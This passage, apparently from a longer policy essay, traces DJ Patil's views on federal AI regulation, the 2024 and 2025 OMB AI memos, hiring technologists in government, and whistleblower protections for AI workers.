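The letter is the strongest evidence of Patil's view of the federal rules. On the Software Misadventures podcast in early 2024, he appears to have mentioned the order in passing, when he noted that agencies now had to have an AI officer as well as a data officer. He talked at more length about regulation and generative AI.

Three months before the letter, the head of the AI company Snorkel asked Patil whether responsible AI would come from a few regulated companies or from open source. Patil didn't choose between them, but said he preferred guardrails that develop along with the technology. In the transcript, Snorkel AI's *Former U.S. Chief Data Scientist on past and future of data science*, he said that federal policy "can never be a scalpel" and is more of a hammer, which makes it a bad fit for a technology at an early stage. He warned that once Congress passes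 a law, nobody should expect an update for 30 years or more, citing the laws on health privacy and genetic discrimination. He was also skeptical of relying on a new AI agency, since the International Atomic Energy Agency was created 12 years after the first nuclear explosion.

An OMB memo avoids some of these problems, and OMB moved its lists of high-risk uses to an appendix to make them easier to revise. But President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the 2025 OMB memo replaced this one after only about a year.

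On Software Misadventures, Patil said that governments usually regulate after somebody has done harm, and gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which exists because people used to sell poisonous medicines. He thought technology companies had already done enough damage, through misinformation and the effect of social media on girls' mental health, to make regulation fair if they didn't act responsibly. But he worried about regulatory capture, in which the rules are so demanding that only big companies can afford to follow them. The risk of capture is also a reason to favor open source, though he didn't make that connection there.

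Patil was enthusiastic but careful about generative AI. He told Snorkel that the country was investing too little and called this a "Sputnik" moment. But he didn't think language models were ready to replace people in medical care. He wanted them to help staff by summarizing a patient's chart, with references so that a doctor could check the summary. He also wanted AI to sort incoming messages at Crisis Text Line, a charity he had helped found as a board member, so that people in immediate danger would reach a counselor first. He rightly saw this as safer than letting software tell people they are fine. But anyone the software wrongly ranks as low-risk will wait longer, so a system that only sorts messages needs testing too.

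Patil expected the biggest early gains to come from "stupid boring problems," such as filling in the same medical form 15 times. People are glad to be rid of these tasks, and he thought they were easier to automate without causing harm.

### Technologists in government

Patil bases his case for hiring technologists on what he saw in meetings. While still in office, he told FedScoop that people in the Oval Office and elsewhere would look around and ask, "who here is the technologist?" If there isn't one in the room, officials may approve a system without knowing how it might fail. The draft memo made technologists more important because it called for agencies to judge whether a model's tests were good enough.

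He didn't think technical skill was enough. He told Snorkel AI that President Obama once asked his team to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence. When they reported back, Obama said they were missing the point and that the change would be much bigger than they realized. Patil decided they had been too deep in their own subjects to see it. Their later report on AI still predicted that it would mostly disrupt low-paid jobs such as driving. He now considers that a mistake, because professional work such as law turned out to be more exposed. He concluded that teams need people from many backgrounds, and that the people a technology affects "have to have a seat at the table."

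Getting technical staff into government can depend on luck and persistence. Denice Ross and Clarence Wardell, who worked on the Police Data Initiative, were originally on a fellowship at the Department of Energy. Patil recalled on Software Misadventures that they came to him with ideas about policing, and he set about recruiting them from the department.

The 2023 order tried to make this more systematic. But OMB refused to set detailed qualifications for chief AI officers, saying agencies differ too much in size and mission. It also didn't adopt a suggestion to eventually make the role full-time, so an agency could give the title to an official who already had another job. Some commenters wanted agencies to build and run AI with their own staff whenever feasible. OMB called such a rule "impractical and intrusive," though it encouraged agencies to train their existing staff.

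The White House reported in July 2024 that the talent surge had brought in more than 200 people. That is a useful number of specialists, but it averages fewer than ten for each of the 24 largest agencies and doesn't measure what they achieved. Many of the gains were also fragile. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, and closed 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies.

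## 2025 and 2026: the call for a steering wheel

In September 2025, Patil called for public policy to steer AI. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 AI executive order, and OMB had replaced its 2024 memo on April 3. The new memo keeps more of the old rules than might be expected after a change of president.

### What survived in the 2025 OMB memo

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two memos and found that most of the structure and much of the substance had carried over. Agencies must still test a high-risk system before they use it, monitor it afterwards and train the staff who operate it. An agency that doesn't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo and so has a reason to stress its legacy, but both memos do require agencies to stop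 using systems that don't comply.

The 2024 memo had one category for AI that affects people's rights and another for AI that affects safety. The 2025 memo merges them into "high-impact" AI, which covers roughly the same systems. Each memo lists uses that are presumed to be covered, and both lists include law enforcement risk assessments. But the 2025 list leaves out voting systems and many uses in education, such as software that detects cheating, influences admissions or recommends discipline. An agency can still decide that one of these is high-impact, but it no longer has to presume that it is.

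The biggest loss for individuals was in protection against discrimination. Friedler and Selbst count the lower priority of bias and equity as one of the two biggest changes. Civil rights are still part of the definition of high-impact AI, and people can still get a human review and appeal a decision where appropriate. But OMB dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination between groups and to notify people harmed by an AI decision. A veteran who loses a benefit may therefore have a right to appeal but never learn that software played a part. An agency that checks only a system's overall accuracy could also miss a gap in error rates between groups, like the hypothetical insurer's.

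Friedler and Selbst think so much survived because a government needs documents like this to function. An executive order is too general for an agency to follow, while a rule written for one system would be useless for others. The memos have to cover everything from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Congress had also passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring OMB to issue guidance on federal AI, and those laws still applied after Trump revoked the order. The 2025 memo was in force when Friedler and Selbst published their article late that year. Because of the two laws, OMB would probably have to replace the memo rather than just withdraw it.

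### What Patil told Kevin Werbach

Patil appeared on Wharton professor Kevin Werbach's podcast, *The Road to Accountable AI*, in an episode released on September 4, 2025. The podcast's notes, *DJ Patil*, summarize his views without quoting him, so everything here from the interview, including the line about the steering wheel, is a paraphrase.

According to the notes, Patil thought the mission he had in government was more critical than ever. He complained that organizations have plenty of dashboards but often fail to make decisions. He had suggested a remedy in April, when he said in Microsoft's *DJ Patil on Using AI to Move Fast and Fix Things* (2025) that leaders should ask "what's required to cut the timeline in half" and what it would take to double the impact.

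His example of underused federal data was the Million Veteran Program, in which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) collects genetic samples and health records from volunteers. He thought this data could speed up cures for major diseases. He blamed the lack of progress on funding gaps, bureaucratic resistance and disagreement with Congress.

The VA does use some of its data. At a congressional hearing eleven days after the episode came out, a speaker described REACH VET, which began in 2017. The program uses an AI model to identify the small group of veterans at greatest risk of suicide, so that staff can offer them care before a crisis. Friedler and Selbst note that the VA also runs fairly simple statistical models that sort its patients by risk. Patil's complaint is more convincing for genetic data, which is harder to use because a treatment needs years of laboratory work and trials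 even after researchers find a promising gene.

Some of the bureaucratic resistance may also have a good reason. Genomes are hard to anonymize, and the principles Patil worked on in 2015 for a similar program prohibited re-identifying participants without authorization. An official who is slow to share veterans' DNA may be protecting such a promise. More money and staff would help the VA review requests faster, but they would not remove the need for review.

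On AI itself, Patil was impressed by tools that help patients ask their doctors the right questions, by better customer service and by the number of new companies. He had four worries:

- Access to AI may be unequal. A tool that prepares one patient for an appointment does nothing for another who can't afford it.
- AI may disrupt people's jobs.
- People may become complacent and rely too much on imperfect systems.
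- There aren't enough guardrails to prevent harmful misuse.

Complacency is a particular problem for the OMB memo, which relies on trained staff to oversee AI. A caseworker who has seen a hundred correct recommendations in a row may not look closely at the next one. Training may help, but an agency would also need to check how often its staff catch the system's mistakes.

### Steering and speed

According to the notes, the country needs a steering wheel, in the form of public policy to make AI serve the public good, rather than "relentlessly stepping on the gas" in the AI race. The administration itself used the image of a race, calling its July 2025 AI action plan "Winning the AI Race." Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* reports that OSTP had received more than 10,000 comments to draw on.

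Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and argued that earlier executive orders had chilled innovation. They also praised the plan's support for open source. Patil had asked OMB in 2023 to favor open source, but he didn't share their enthusiasm for a race.

The reasoning behind Patil's steering wheel metaphor is probably that AI companies, unlike racers on a set course, can choose their direction as well as their speed, and will tend to build what pays best, which may not be what the public most needs. A treatment for a rare disease, for instance, has few customers. This reasoning gives the government grounds to favor some uses of AI and discourage others.

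In April, Microsoft had summarized Patil's view as "step on the gas" when applying AI to the toughest problems. Patil said he had spent a lot of time with the parents of children with rare diseases, and "there is no time to waste." He also said it was a matter of "being intentional about what problem we're trying to solve." The April and September interviews are consistent if he wants to go fast on problems that people have chosen for good reasons but objects to speed as a goal in itself.

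Someone who takes the race seriously could reply that steering takes time, because every test delays a product while China keeps working. Casado and colleagues cite China's rapid progress as one reason the debate changed. Opening the veterans' data to more researchers is a partial answer, since it would steer AI toward medicine and also speed up the work. But requiring tests for error rates that differ between groups does slow a release, and people who want that requirement should be willing to defend the delay.

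The steering wheel metaphor also leaves out brakes, which a car needs when it is going too fast to turn. The duty to stop in the 2025 OMB memo is a brake, and Patil and his co-authors wanted companies to have one in 2018. It is unclear whether he would now slow the development of the most powerful models. Whether to do so has since become a central question in Washington. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes one possible coalition in Congress that would constrain the pace of AI development and another that would speed up AI adoption, and a call for steering is compatible with either.

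Patil said little about what the policy should be. In the podcast's summary, he names no law, agency or standard, and doesn't say who should steer. Public policy could mean research money, access to data, rules for what agencies buy, or bans. Almost everyone in the debate would agree that AI should serve the public good, so the hard choices are about which policies would achieve that.

He returned to the subject on a marketing podcast on January 6, 2026. According to the episode notes, CMO Confidential's *An Update From the Front Lines of AI* (2026), he compared the timeline of AI's evolution with that of culture and policy. He had earlier given Microsoft a rough version of part of this comparison, saying that AI goes through ten rounds of releases a year while culture moves at "1x speed." He thought adoption was "lumpy" and that culture held companies back more than technology did. The topics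 listed in the notes also include job cuts and the view that AI wasn't "ready" yet but was getting close, though models have improved a great deal since then.

If policy is that slow, a steering wheel will respond late. Governments could avoid this delay by using controls they already have. Patil described a hierarchy of AI needs with power, data and water at the bottom. Governments regulate power and water, so they could set conditions on new data centers without first understanding the latest model. Nothing in the notes shows that Patil proposed this.

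### The Georgetown talk

Patil spoke at Georgetown University on November 4, 2025, with Lisa Singh, who chairs its computer science department. The event, the Beeck Center's *Civic Tech Live* (2025), was mainly for students, and much of his advice was about what they could do themselves.

He told them that a diverse team is more likely to notice a blind spot. A company that chooses not to have a diverse team will either "harm somebody" or build something that will "fundamentally lose in the market," he said, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. The 2018 checklist he co-wrote includes a question about the range of backgrounds on a team. The claim about harm is plausible, since a colleague who had once applied for welfare as a parent might have caught the bias against parents that Amsterdam missed.

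The claim about the market is weaker. A company loses money on a bad product if the people it hurts can go elsewhere, but a welfare applicant can't pick another city's fraud model, and people in jail have even less choice. A business that sells software to a government has to please the officials who buy the software, not the people it judges, so the business won't lose sales over many of its mistakes.

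Patil's better argument for listening to those people came from a jail visit during a justice data project, when he asked inmates what they wished the president knew. Yarowsky (2025) reports in *Civic Technology and the Institutionalization of Human-Centered Data* that the visit "flipped" his order of thinking, and he decided to start with the people instead of the data. He told the students to do the same and to meet the people their technology would affect. This goes further than hiring a diverse team, since even a diverse group of engineers may include nobody who has been in jail.

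The Hoya paraphrases Patil as saying that legislation has largely failed to prevent the misuse of data, and that government should partner with large businesses. He told students to join companies and "try to make change from within." He also said that they should speak up, and that "there are some areas where we should have whistleblower protections."

### How much insiders can change

Other guests on Werbach's podcast have doubted that insiders can do much. The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor argued that self-regulation by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is likely to fail because the incentives to gather power and wealth are too strong. Ravit Dotan, who studies AI ethics, said that companies often know what they should do but put ethics in a separate team without power or resources and discourage engineers from raising concerns. Trey Causey pointed out that when a responsible-AI team prevents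 harm, nobody sees its success. He thought such teams needed the technical skill to build solutions themselves, which supports Patil's advice to join.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. A senior employee could therefore support such a warning without first resigning. These cases suggest that insiders can inform the public, but they don't show that insiders can change what a company builds.

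Government employees can face the same difficulty. Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee investigated the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and its handling of Social Security data. They reported that officials who questioned DOGE lost their positions, while its associates took jobs such as chief information officer and could approve their colleagues' projects. The report comes from the president's opponents, but it shows why including technologists in decisions isn't enough if they can't object without losing their jobs.

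California now gives some AI workers part of the protection Patil wanted. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed five weeks before the Georgetown talk, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, much like the channels Patil and his co-authors proposed in 2018. But the act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it mostly doesn't cover the data misuse Patil discussed at Georgetown. Someone who finds that a health company is misusing patients' data, or that an insurer's model wrongly flags one group twice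 as often as others, would have to rely on other laws.

### Whether policy can steer without new laws

Patil wants public policy to steer AI but doubts that legislation works. These views fit together best if by policy he means more than legislation. The government can open a data set, decide what software to buy or require agencies to test it, often without a new act of Congress, and it can adjust these measures as the technology changes. Employees can warn the public about what officials can't see. This is close to how Patil worked in office, for example on the Police Data Initiative. His doubt at Georgetown was also narrower, about data misuse and what laws had achieved so far.

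That reading has some gaps. An OMB memo binds federal agencies, but not a private insurer or an AI company selling to the public. Partnerships with large businesses won't reach a company that doesn't want to join, and they may benefit investors like Patil whose companies sell to government. Congress also controls the money for the VA's research, and protecting whistleblowers from a private employer requires a law.

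Congress rarely updates its laws, as Patil has complained, so it shouldn't put technical details in them. It can instead set a duty in law and leave the details to an office that can revise them. It did this for federal agencies' use of AI in 2020 and 2022, and OMB has since rewritten the details once without another vote in Congress. A similar law for private companies could require them to test systems that make important decisions about people, and let a regulator update the tests.
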